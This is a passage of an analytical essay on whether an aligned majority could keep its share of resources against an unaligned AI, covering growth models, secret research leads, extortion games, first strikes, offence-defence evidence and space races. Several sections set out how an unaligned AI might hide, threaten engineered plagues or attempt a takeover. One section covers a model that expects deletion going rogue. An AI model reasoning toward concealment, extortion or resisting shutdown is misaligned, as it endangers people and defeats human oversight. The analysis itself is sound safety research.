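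How fast technology spreads depends partly on who does the copying. If a factory's workers need two years to understand a new machine, and the leader's AI systems replace it with a better one every month, the factory will never catch up by copying. But if the factory has AI systems nearly as good as the leader's, copying should speed up about as much as inventing does, because the copier can learn from the finished product. So the majority is safer from being outgrown if many of its members have good AI systems, but those systems, or what they publish, may also help an unaligned AI keep up.

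The spread of technology would eventually matter even if it were slow. Davidson expects a leader's growth to stop when it reaches the limits of technology, after which others can catch up. A lead would be permanent only if the leader had used it to take something others couldn't get later, such as most of the resources in space.

#### A company that outgrows the world

Unaligned AI is more likely to control a company at first than a country, and Davidson asks whether a company could also outgrow the world. The company would need a temporary monopoly on the best AI, which he thinks it might extend by buying up chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. During the monopoly, it would have almost all of the world's skilled thinking but very few of the world's machines and buildings.

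He estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it, about a quarter of a percent, and has nine months before others catch up in AI. If its machines can build copies of themselves once a month, nine doublings take it to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has combined.

Davidson originally thought this scenario unlikely, because he expected that soon after AI reaches human level, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that the nine months should start after AI systems have rapidly improved their own software, when they would be much better at designing machines. He thinks this makes the scenario more plausible, but still unlikely. The company would have to keep its monopoly and persuade governments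 not to intervene while it built industrial power that could be turned to military use.

This scenario challenges the 99% claim more seriously than steady growth at slightly different rates does. The company wins because it has a capability that the majority temporarily lacks, so the majority can't copy its strategy in time.

### A model of self-reinforcing leads

In Davidson's equation, size makes an economy grow faster. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, instead models how a lead in technology could produce a larger lead. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation where this feedback widens the gap until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance.

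The model has a leading bloc and a following one. It tracks the gap in the quality of their AI, $\Delta x$, the gap in how widely they use it, $\Delta z$, and the gap in the hardware they have to run it, $\Delta h$. In some versions it also tracks a gap in other capital. The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower. Once the leader's initial head start is over, and if there is enough hardware, the gaps change according to

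$$\Delta\dot x=\lambda_x\Delta x+\beta\Delta z,\qquad \Delta\dot z=\rho\Delta x+\lambda_z\Delta z,$$

where a dot means the rate of change per year. The number $\beta$ measures how much a bloc learns from using its AI, and $\rho$ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. If $\lambda_x$ is negative, the quality gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies the leader. If it is positive, the gap feeds itself, as it might if the leader used its AI to build better AI. The number $\lambda_z$ does the same for the gap in use.

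The blocs converge if

$$\lambda_x+\lambda_z<0\quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_x\lambda_z>\beta\rho.$$

Suppose both gaps would shrink by 20% a year if they didn't affect each other, so $\lambda_x=\lambda_z=-0.2$ and their product is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, then $\beta\rho$ is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the blocs converge. If both are 0.3, then $\beta\rho$ is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the blocs diverge even though the follower copies the leader just as fast. They diverge because using AI improves it and improving it leads to more use, which widens the gaps faster than copying narrows them.

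A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI but doesn't guarantee convergence. The leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI, learn from it and earn still more. If capital adjusts quickly, this loop makes the gap grow when $\beta\mu>\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$, where $\mu$ measures how much an income gap adds to the hardware gap and $\lambda_h$ measures how fast the hardware gap would otherwise close. Slow capital markets delay divergence but can't prevent it if the gaps in AI quality and use already reinforce each other.

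#### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The leader started with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The blocs converged in about 21% of all runs. In about 51%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the other 28%, the gap was growing but hadn't reached that size, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

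A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When capital adjusted quickly, the gap reached 100-fold in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month head start. But the share of runs that converged stayed near 20% in every case. So in the model, the feedbacks determine whether the gap grows, and the length of the initial lead affects how large it gets within 20 years.

These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for $\lambda_x$, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. The range is −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about five eighths of the runs have a positive value, which means that a quality gap reinforces itself. All of those runs diverge, and they account for 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Sytsma derived the upper end of the range partly from guesses that half of software progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the leader's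 gain from automated AI research persists.

How often the runs reached a 100-fold gap depends heavily on the sign of $\lambda_x$. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive value, and 1,942 of these (roughly 78%) reached the gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative value, and only 82 of these (about 5%) reached it. If the other ranges are right, someone who sees a one-in-five chance that quality gaps are self-reinforcing should put the overall chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20% rather than 51%.

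#### Acting early

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could use once the leader was five times as rich. One, which he calls full-stack denial, strictly limits the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, uses standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

| Policy, at medium strength | Extreme gaps avoided if quality gaps feed themselves | Extreme gaps avoided otherwise |
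|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 6% | 68% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.6% | 15% |

The strongest version of denial avoided 12% of the extreme gaps when quality gaps were self-reinforcing and 93% when they were not, though the 93% comes from only about 80 runs. Acting earlier helped, especially when quality gaps were self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial that began well before the fivefold gap avoided about a quarter of the extreme gaps. A majority that waits for proof that an opponent is pulling ahead may therefore act too late to stop it.

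The model helps explain how leads can grow, but it doesn't directly test the 99% claim. It assumes both blocs can rely on their AI systems, and leaves out misalignment, misuse and loss of control. If the leader's AI is secretly unaligned, the leader's growing income strengthens the AI instead of the people who think they own it. In that case, trying to win the race would be the wrong policy.

Sytsma's model measures income gaps per person, and its equations don't depend on how large the blocs are. A bloc with 1% of the world's people and 100 times everyone else's income per person would earn about half of the world's income. So size protects a majority in Davidson's equation but not in Sytsma's model, where a small party with better AI can overtake a large one. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether growth will be limited mainly by the amount of labour and machinery or by the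 quality of AI.

### How one project could pull ahead

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that, contrary to a common objection, one project could gain a decisive lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 useful ideas a year, while one project finds 20 and keeps them secret. After three years, the rest of the world has 300 new ideas and the project has 360, although it produced only a sixth of them.

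The correction in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* implies that those 60 extra ideas give a shorter lead in time as progress speeds up. At 100 ideas a year, the rest of the world needs about seven months to find another 60. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rest of the world needs only about three weeks.

Much therefore depends on how long secrets last. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, since people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still took four more years to build its first bomb. England's laws to keep its early industrial technology at home failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise, but he thought a single AI project would be much easier to secure than an entire economy.

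Kokotajlo also thought that a leading project could afford not to sell its inventions. DeepMind, Google's AI company, was losing around a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it. Christiano objected that companies sell their technology because the income pays for more research. A project that refused to sell would fall behind its competitors, particularly in a fast-growing economy, where a rich investor can soon become relatively poor. Kokotajlo agreed that this was true in the long run but thought a few years might be enough.

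A company can get around the problem by selling a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. A government can get around it by taxing a booming economy and spending the money on a secret project, whose budget then grows along with the economy. The government project seems more worrying for a majority, because its own members' taxes would pay for it. If the resulting AI were unaligned, it could start with far more than 1% of the world's resources.

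#### Coalitions against a leader

The other projects could unite and stop the leader from using their ideas. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than a trade embargo because he thought AI research depends more on a few talented people talking to each other than on millions of ordinary transactions. He also noted that one could treat a successful coalition as a single project with a decisive lead.

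In the discussion that followed, Christiano said he expected such a coalition to look much like the present world economy. Kokotajlo disagreed because a coalition that wide couldn't keep secrets, whereas a single company can hide its methods from everybody else. He expected two or three coalitions of similar strength instead of one large alliance against the leader.

This asymmetry especially affects the aligned majority. If 99 groups publish their ideas so that they can all grow quickly, an unaligned AI can read them too while keeping its own discoveries secret. According to Kokotajlo's corrected argument, however, an AI that produces 1% of the ideas can't gain much time this way. If the other groups publish 99 ideas for every one it hides, a year of its secrets is worth less than four days of the majority's research. But if the AI does 30% of the strategically relevant research, the share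 at which Kokotajlo still expected a decisive lead, a year of its secrets would be worth about five months of the majority's research.

### How long leads have lasted so far

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model led for about seven weeks.

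Progress at the top of the index has also been fairly steady, at around 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, seven weeks of progress is about two points. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) are 20 points apart. This looks much more like a continuous takeoff with several close competitors than one project leaving the others behind.

Seven weeks is also less than half of 0.3 years, the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive. GPT-4 was the leading model for a year, which is longer than that, but his estimate assumed technology advancing at least ten times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution. OpenAI's year-long lead in 2023 gave it a better product but nowhere near the ability to defeat every other power.

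These figures may understate how long companies lead, because a model's time at the top ends even when its own developer replaces it with a better one. The index also misses any lead that a company keeps secret. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing their best work early in the takeoff. The public ranking might then show a close race among models that are all well behind the best one.

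Short leads are evidence that gaps in quality haven't strongly reinforced themselves. At the top of Sytsma's range, where $\lambda_x$ is 0.5, a gap would double about every 17 months even without the other feedbacks. Frequent changes of leader fit badly with that growth rate, although the effect of a value of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from chance over two years. These changes also happened while people still did much of the research. If AI systems take over most of it, the leader's better AI would do more to improve its next model, and the feedback could become stronger than the record so far suggests.

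## Threats, first strikes and the need to keep people alive

Growth changes each group's share of the world's resources, but a war or a deliberate disaster could shrink the total. The division theorem doesn't cover that case, because the proof in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* relies on shares always adding up to one. If somebody can destroy part of the total, the majority may not have much left even if it limits the rival to a hundredth.

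Copying can even make the loss worse. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets its way, and has a 1% chance of carrying out the threat. A majority that ignores the threat can expect about 98% of the future. If each of the majority's 99 groups instead makes the same threat, with its own 1% chance of carrying it out, the world survives with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. All 100 parties are still in the same position, as the theorem requires, but the majority's expected share has fallen to 36%.

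### What a threat is worth

In Christiano's example, 99% of agents hold one set of values, X, and 1% hold another, Y. The Y-agents may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless everyone accepts an even split. He had no strong view about how serious this problem is but could imagine it being "a big deal".

The X-agents can't credibly make the same threat because they care about what would be lost. Carrying it out would destroy the 99% they already have for the sake of the last 1%. The Y-agents would lose only their own 1%, or nothing if they don't mind an empty universe.

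An equally believable threat also gains more against a richer victim. If a victim holds a share $v$ and thinks that refusing will lead to destruction with probability $p$, refusing leaves it with an expected share of $(1-p)v$, so it should be willing to give up as much as $pv$. If $p$ is 5%, the Y-agents can get almost five percentage points and end up with about 6% of the world. The X-agents can get at most a twentieth of one point with an equally believable threat. To get an even split, the Y-agents need $p$ to be about 49.5%, which is high for a threat that would also destroy the party making it.

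A party can make such a threat more believable by committing to it in advance, for instance with a device that goes off automatically. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, so that groups with different values could trade without trusting each other. Extortionists could presumably use the same technology to commit to their threats.

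The essay explains how a threat differs from a trade, using the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. If Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, he will probably see the world as worse than if she had never existed, whether or not he gives in. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources through extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. If bad outcomes count for more than good ones, using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Forethought says it has not looked deeply into the subject. There is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

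### Wei Dai's button game

Dai constructed a small game in which player A loses because she cares about what happens if her opponent, B, wins. A would be fairly happy if B won, while B cares only about his own victory.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

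To solve the game, start at the end and work backwards:

1. If both players pass, B expects $0.5\times3=1.5$, and A expects $0.5\times3+0.5\times2=2.5$.
2. On his turn, B can therefore get 1.5 by passing, 0 by surrendering or $0.6\times3=1.8$ by pressing. He presses.
3. On her turn, A knows this. Passing gives her $0.6\times2=1.2$, pressing gives her $0.6\times3=1.8$, and surrendering gives her 2. She surrenders.

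Nobody presses the button, and the outcome is efficient because any other would be worse for B. But A is certain to lose, whereas if B could have promised to pass, both passing would have been worth 2.5 to A.

A also loses out if B moves first. He knows that A will pass on her turn, because passing is worth 2.5 to her and pressing only 1.8. Passing would therefore give him 1.5, so he presses, which gives him 1.8. A is left with 1.2, and this time there is a 40% chance that both lose.

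The result depends on how much A values a victory for B. If B's victory were worth less than 1.8 to her, she would press the button herself and have a 60% chance of winning. So the game doesn't describe people who think a universe full of paperclips is worth almost nothing. It better fits a rivalry between two groups of people, or an unaligned AI that would leave everyone alive and comfortable.

Dai's players also can't divide the prize. Suppose they can, and an AI with 1% of the resources has a button that gives it everything 2% of the time and otherwise destroys everything. The AI would rather press the button than settle for 1%, but it would accept any share above 2% instead. The majority would accept almost any split, because it can expect nothing if the AI presses. John Nash's standard bargaining rule gives each side what it could expect without a deal plus half of what the deal saves,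 if both value resources in direct proportion to the amount. The AI would get 51%, close to the even split in Christiano's example.

### Whether the long-run contest has a fixed total

Dai presented the game as evidence against using strategy-stealing as a default, since technological races obviously aren't contests over a fixed total. Greenblatt replied that if people have almost completely solved alignment, the situation is mostly unit-sum for those who care mainly about the long term, because they want long-run resources and what one party gets another can't have. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

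In response, Dai pointed to large wars, which could destroy or degrade much of what the parties are competing for. (He also thought a race to colonise space could waste resources.) The possibility of war breaks the assumption even if no war happens, because a ruthless party can threaten mutual destruction and a more altruistic one can't copy that strategy.

Greenblatt expected negotiation to be fairly easy, given the values he thinks the parties are likely to have. Dai answered that negotiation is easy in the button game too, and the cautious player still loses. Dai seems right, because two people who both value money in proportion to its amount can still divide it unevenly if only one is willing to burn it. Greenblatt's reply works if nobody can destroy much, or if others can prevent the destruction using few resources. Whether either condition holds is partly a factual question about weapons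 and defences.

Another participant defended the way people use the idea of strategy-stealing. In his experience, they look for specific reasons why it would fail and try to work out how much each one matters, rather than assuming it holds. By his count, only two of Christiano's eleven failures are about the total not being fixed.

### People's bodies and machines' supplies

People need air, food and protection from disease, while an AI needs electricity, cooling, chips and factories to replace worn-out chips. Christiano lists human fragility among eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, because an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on. An aligned AI can't respond with a plague of its own, because disease can't harm the unaligned AI.

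He notes that the asymmetry may also go the other way, since machines depend on complex infrastructure. For now, that infrastructure depends on people. If a plague kept the staff of power stations and chip factories at home, the AI that released it would eventually lose its electricity and spare parts. The threat of a plague becomes more believable as robots take over this work.

According to Christiano, the underlying problem is that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of someone's values only if the person is there to consult. An AI that works for a particular person needs her alive, or at least a very good record of her, to determine what to do with the resources it has gathered, whereas a paperclip maximiser can pursue its goal without consulting anyone. Christiano thinks storing people and reviving them later would be workable in an extreme case. Most people would be very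 unhappy with a world that required this, but he considers it almost certain that it won't come to that.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be hard for AI to kill everyone. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, RAND researchers found that AI could cause human extinction but only with extreme difficulty, and that pandemics are a more likely route than nuclear war or climate change. But extortion wouldn't require the ability to kill everyone, because a believable threat to kill one person in ten would be enough to get large concessions from most governments.

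### Recklessness

Some actors may not care whether the world survives, so they can use productive but dangerous methods that more cautious actors can't copy. Christiano calls this recklessness, and he includes in it commitments that help in bargaining but could sacrifice part of the universe.

A small party may take such risks even if it cares whether the world survives. Suppose a technology doubles its user's resources but has a 5% chance of destroying everything. An AI with 1% of the world's resources would own almost 2% if it succeeded, so using the technology would raise its expected share to 1.9%. A majority with 99% has hardly anything left to gain, and using the technology would lower its expected share to 94.5%. The AI would benefit on average even if the chance of destruction were 49%, because others bear nearly all of the loss. If resources were split equally among 100 groups and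 each used the technology once, the world would have a 0.6% chance of surviving.

Christiano considers recklessness a minor problem because wiping out humanity by accident seems to him much harder than doing it deliberately. Dai noticed that the list had no separate entry for people who try to wipe out humanity. Some people want to end all life, for example to eliminate suffering, and they could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage and that this might deserve its own entry. His argument therefore makes recklessness look minor only compared with deliberate attacks, and it doesn't show that a majority is safe from either.

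### First strikes by a hidden rival

Unlike an extortionist, which has to reveal itself, an attacker does better if nobody knows it exists. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that an unaligned AI with 1% of the resources would hide from the other 99%, then try to wipe out humanity in a single strike. The commenter thought current technology heavily favours attackers, so even 0.25% of the world's resources would give such an attacker a high chance of victory.

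To show why copying wouldn't help, the commenter described a duel between two equally fast cowboys. If one of them learns to shoot first by watching the other, he learns it too late. Someone replied that nobody has to watch, as long as an equally good strategy exists. The commenter accepted this but objected that the majority's equivalent of a surprise attack is to destroy the AI with overwhelming force, which requires knowing about the AI, while the AI already knows about people.

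A defender of Christiano argued that he had covered this in three of his eleven items: human fragility, recklessness, and people wanting things other than long-run influence. The commenter thought this wasn't enough and that the post should have said at the start that the AI could eliminate everyone else. The commenter expected the AI to get 100% of the future unless the balance of attack and defence was very different or secrecy failed.

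The three items help explain why an attack would hurt people more than machines and why most people won't live in bunkers to avoid one. Secrecy is also an advantage, so the commenter seems right that it deserves more attention. But 100% is too high a default, because others have many chances to discover a long preparation. For example, suppose an AI needs two years to prepare a strike that would succeed 30% of the time if nobody expected it.

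| Chance of discovery each month | Chance of staying hidden for two years | Chance of a successful strike |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 9% |
| 10% | 8% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

An AI may also attack before it is ready. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a system that wants to survive and expects its developers to delete it has good reason to attempt a takeover even if success is unlikely. It quotes Toby Ord's observation that a model due to be replaced within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance. An AI might also overestimate itself, or want something short of global control. So it is plausible that the first attempts will come from systems no stronger than the people they face. Those attempts would probably fail and give everyone a warning, but a more patient system could also learn from the failures.

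Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that even careful people with powerful aligned AI might not be able to protect the world from an out-of-control AI that somebody else builds later. Such an AI could use war, disease or famine against people, who couldn't use them against it. The defenders would also have to agree among themselves and respect laws and customs, and their AI systems might be slower because developers had made them cautious. An effective defence might require drastic steps that most companies and governments would refuse to take, such as stopping other developers.

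Byrnes's argument seems strongest if one successful attack is enough and the defenders can't prepare for it. If they can prepare, a majority with 99% of the resources can put 99 times as much into defence as its rival can put into attack. Even if defence took ten times the resources of attack, the rival wouldn't have the upper hand, as long as protection exists and the majority spends the resources on it.

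### Evidence on attack and defence

Researchers call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is limited evidence, but an advantage for attackers is at least plausible, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to make and distribute every mask and vaccine dose.

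The evidence on cyber security is more mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers it almost certain that AI will make attacks more effective and efficient by 2027, but also expects AI to help defenders. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%.

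Whether 61% is good enough depends on what an attacker has to do. An attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has ten flaws and the system has a 61% chance of repairing each, it repairs all ten less than 1% of the time. But according to the report, most attacks take several steps, and defenders can notice any of them. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 20% chance of being noticed, about one attack in nine goes undetected.

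*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that AI will shift the balance towards attackers. Many organisations struggle with even basic security, and an AI that completes an attack in minutes may finish before anyone can respond. Other researchers add that attackers can fail often and try again, while a hospital can't easily shut down its systems to install a fix.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested some of these claims in contests where AI agents attacked each other's systems while keeping their own running. It found no statistically significant difference between attackers and defenders when a defence counted as successful only if it kept services available. Multi-stage attacks often didn't finish within the 15 minutes allowed. Defending agents often blocked weak points faster, but sometimes disrupted the service they were protecting.

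These results show that attackers don't always win, but not that attackers and defenders are evenly matched. A real attacker can spend weeks on a target, and the short time limit probably hurt long attacks the most. The contests also used AI agents from 2025, and stronger agents might complete the same attacks in time.

A majority that is well defended on average can still have poorly defended members. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organisations that lag behind in security. Leading firms will pay for the best defences, but others won't or can't. The paper summarises work by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to give people more software to defend, and more complex software. AI may also speed up the discovery of flaws, though it could help engineers design systems with fewer of them. An attacker with 1% of the resources can ignore the best-protected companies and look for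 a neglected water plant or hospital. A majority's total spending on security is therefore a poor measure of its safety if the money goes to those who are already well protected.

### Defences and what they cost

A majority can make threats of physical harm less effective by protecting people. In a study of civil defence, RAND examined three catastrophic pathogens: one that spreads rapidly between people, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that multiplies in the environment and threatens people, animals and plants. It assessed the requirements and costs of using highly protective respirators, air cleaning, safe zones, and detection networks that aren't limited to pathogens specified in advance. It stressed the need to plan ahead for the workers who keep vital services running.

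Protecting those workers first leaves other people exposed, at least for a while. Respirators also don't protect crops, so the third pathogen would require protected food supplies or safe zones where people could live for a long time. Greenblatt concedes that an aligned group might have to take very undesirable measures, such as staying in a bunker and limiting what it hears from outside, to keep up with a ruthless rival.

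Shelters could preserve the majority's share of influence with far fewer resources than it would take to keep the majority alive. If ten thousand people survived in a shelter and their AI systems kept control of the world's factories, those people might still direct 99% of the resources after everyone else had died. But a threat to kill everyone else would still work as extortion, because the people in charge presumably care about more than their share of the future. To remove that threat, the majority has to protect nearly everyone.

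Computer networks are easier to protect in some ways, since a software fix is inexpensive to copy once someone has written it. The main difficulties are that installing fixes interrupts work, disconnecting critical systems makes them less convenient to use, and some organisations would need help because they can't afford the work. Rich members of the majority would have to pay for security at companies and hospitals they don't own. They may have good reason to, if an attack on a poorly protected power plant would also cut off their own electricity.

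Finding hidden rivals early would reduce the risk of first strikes more than any other measure. In the earlier example, raising the monthly chance of discovery from 5% to 20% makes a successful strike about sixty times less likely. But inspectors would need access to data centres and laboratories that owners would rather keep private. Inspectors would also make mistakes, and a government could use the same access against its opponents.

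The majority could commit never to give in to extortion. A rival that believed this would gain nothing by threatening it. But refusing is dangerous if some rivals don't believe the commitment or would enjoy carrying out the threat. Suppose the majority faces ten threats. If it gives up 5% of what it has each time, it ends with about 60% of what it started with. If it always refuses, and each refusal has a 2% chance of leading to destruction, it has about an 18% chance of losing everything and otherwise keeps it all. Refusing is better on average, but many people would choose to give in.

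The parties could also set up a legal system that bans threats and punishes anyone who makes one. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, but isn't sure that everyone would accept such a system or that it would remain stable. Groups that expect to gain from threats have little reason to agree to it.

Finally, people could give a weak AI something to lose. A system that expects deletion loses nothing by gambling, but it might prefer a reliable promise that its developers will store it safely or let it use a small amount of resources later. If the AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount, any offer worth more than 2% of the future would be enough to keep it from pressing the button that succeeds 2% of the time. To avoid rewarding threats, people would have to make the offer before any AI threatened them and give it to systems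 that never did. They would also need to convince an AI that they would keep the promise after it gave up its chance to attack.

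## Races for unclaimed resources in space

Threats and first strikes endanger what people already have, but most of the resources at stake are in space, and nobody owns them yet. According to *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the Sun is only one of about $10^{22}$ stars in the reachable universe. If a party that owned 99% of the Earth never left it, a party that started with the other 1% could expand into space and eventually own nearly everything.

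In Forethought's paper on outgrowing the world, Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. Other countries might foresee being dominated and try to stop it, which could limit it to 60%. But it might get more if it could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, or if the first country to arrive could take everything. Davidson leaves the question open.

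In a race for unclaimed resources in space, a party that arrives a day late can lose a whole star. Christiano argued that the date of colonisation hardly matters, since fifty years is tiny compared with a billion years, and this is true for a civilisation that has space to itself.

### How selection favours the fastest colonists

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled such a race to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. The model assumes that space is nearly empty apart from "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches more seeds. Claimants travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, so nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, and each oasis goes to whoever lands first. Colonists have different values, or values that can change, and each colony acts on its own.

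Suppose a colony launches $N$ seeds, and it takes $A$ launches for one seed to survive the trip. The colony can then expect $G=N/A$ successful offspring. If each generation covers a distance $x$ in time $T$, the colonists at the very front are those whose behaviour solves

$$\max \frac{x}{T}\quad\text{such that}\quad G\ge 1.$$

To see why, suppose colonies at the front average two successful offspring each. Some could launch earlier with fewer seeds, average 1.5 instead, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new front, and others could overtake them in the same way until no colony could give up any more offspring for speed. At that point $G=1$. Each colony puts everything it has grown into seeds, and on average one of them survives.

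Colonists at the front would also give up enormous amounts of resources to make their seeds more durable. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance, halving that risk reduces the number needed from $A$ to $\sqrt{A}$. A million seeds with half the risk would therefore be as useful as a trillion ordinary ones.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonies that fall behind still hurry to catch up if they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they don't stay to build lasting civilisations. They leave behind whatever can't support fast growth, which a slower wave of colonists could use. Hanson thought that neglecting slower waves was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half the volume.

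The outcome in this model doesn't depend on how much of the home planet each group owned. If a few of the majority's 99 groups care more about speed than the rest, their descendants will lead the expansion, and the majority can lose most of space even if there is no unaligned AI.

Selection needs many generations to have this effect, though, and there may not be enough of them. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. Digital probes can also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which would keep their goals from drifting. Colonists who want to use the stars could therefore race as hard as anyone until there was nothing left to claim, and only then start using what they had. The extra instructions for doing this would add almost no mass to a probe. If they slowed it by a trillionth, it would be a hundredth of a light-year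 behind after ten billion light-years.

This is strategy-stealing with a long delay. It requires self-control, which is probably easier to program into probes than to get from people. It preserves the colonists' share, but they have to use up as many resources as their rivals along the way.

### Two galaxies

Wei Dai cited Hanson's paper as a reason to think that space colonisation is closer to a tragedy of the commons than to the division of a fixed total. He illustrated this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Each burns some amount $c$ of its holdings in the race and gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending, which is the contest function with an exponent of one. Player A ends up with

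$$U_A=(0.5-c_A)+\frac{c_A}{c_A+c_B}.$$

A should keep spending until spending another unit gains it only one unit, which happens when $c_B/(c_A+c_B)^2=1$. Since the players are in the same position, each spends 0.25, half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to an even split without racing, each would have finished with 1.

Dai analyzed only the case of equal players, but the same formula applies to a majority with 0.99 and a rival with 0.01. The rival gains from every unit it can spend, so it spends everything. If the majority acts as a single player, its best reply is to spend 0.09. It then wins 90% of the second galaxy and finishes with 1.80, while the rival finishes with 0.10. The rival's share rises from 1% to about 5% of the remaining resources.

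The majority could instead divide into 99 groups that copy the rival's all-out spending. Together they win 99% of the second galaxy, as one would expect from Taylor's theorem. But they have used up all of the first, so they finish with only 0.99 of a galaxy.

| How the majority organises its 0.99 | Burned by the majority | Majority ends with | Rival ends with | Rival's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
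| One bloc | 0.09 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| 2 groups | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.02 | 1.3% |
| 10 groups | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 99 groups, each doing what is best for itself | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 99 groups that copy the rival | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

The majority gets the most resources in the row where its share is smallest. Someone who judged these outcomes only by the majority's share would therefore burn a galaxy to keep the rival from getting a tenth of a galaxy.

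This can happen even if the groups don't copy anybody. In the fourth row, each group looks after only itself, and they burn almost as much because they are racing one another as well as the rival. If they make peace among themselves, the rival gets 0.10 instead of 0.01.

### Why the poorer side fights harder

The rival in this example spends all of its resources on the race, while the majority spends an eleventh of its own. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, describes this as a general feature of power struggles. Poorer contenders often improve their relative position because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. He thought this helped explain why politics redistributes income from rich to poor.

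Heley (2022), in a restatement also titled *The Paradox of Power*, describes Hirshleifer's model, in which each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and what both sides produce goes into a common total. This puts more at risk than Dai's version, in which each player keeps whatever it doesn't spend. If the majority has 99 units and its rival has one, and the model uses the simplest contest function and adds the two sides' outputs together, the majority again does best by spending 9 units on fighting. The rival then gets 10% of the total income, compared with 5% in Dai's model.

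Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough. The same is true in the two-galaxy model, where the rival's share still rises slightly, to 1.5%, if the exponent is 2, but falls to 0.7% if it is 3.

The amount of unclaimed resources also matters. Dai's second galaxy is only as large as the first, but the initial race into space would be for vastly more than anyone owns now. The next table keeps the exponent at one and treats the majority as a single bloc.

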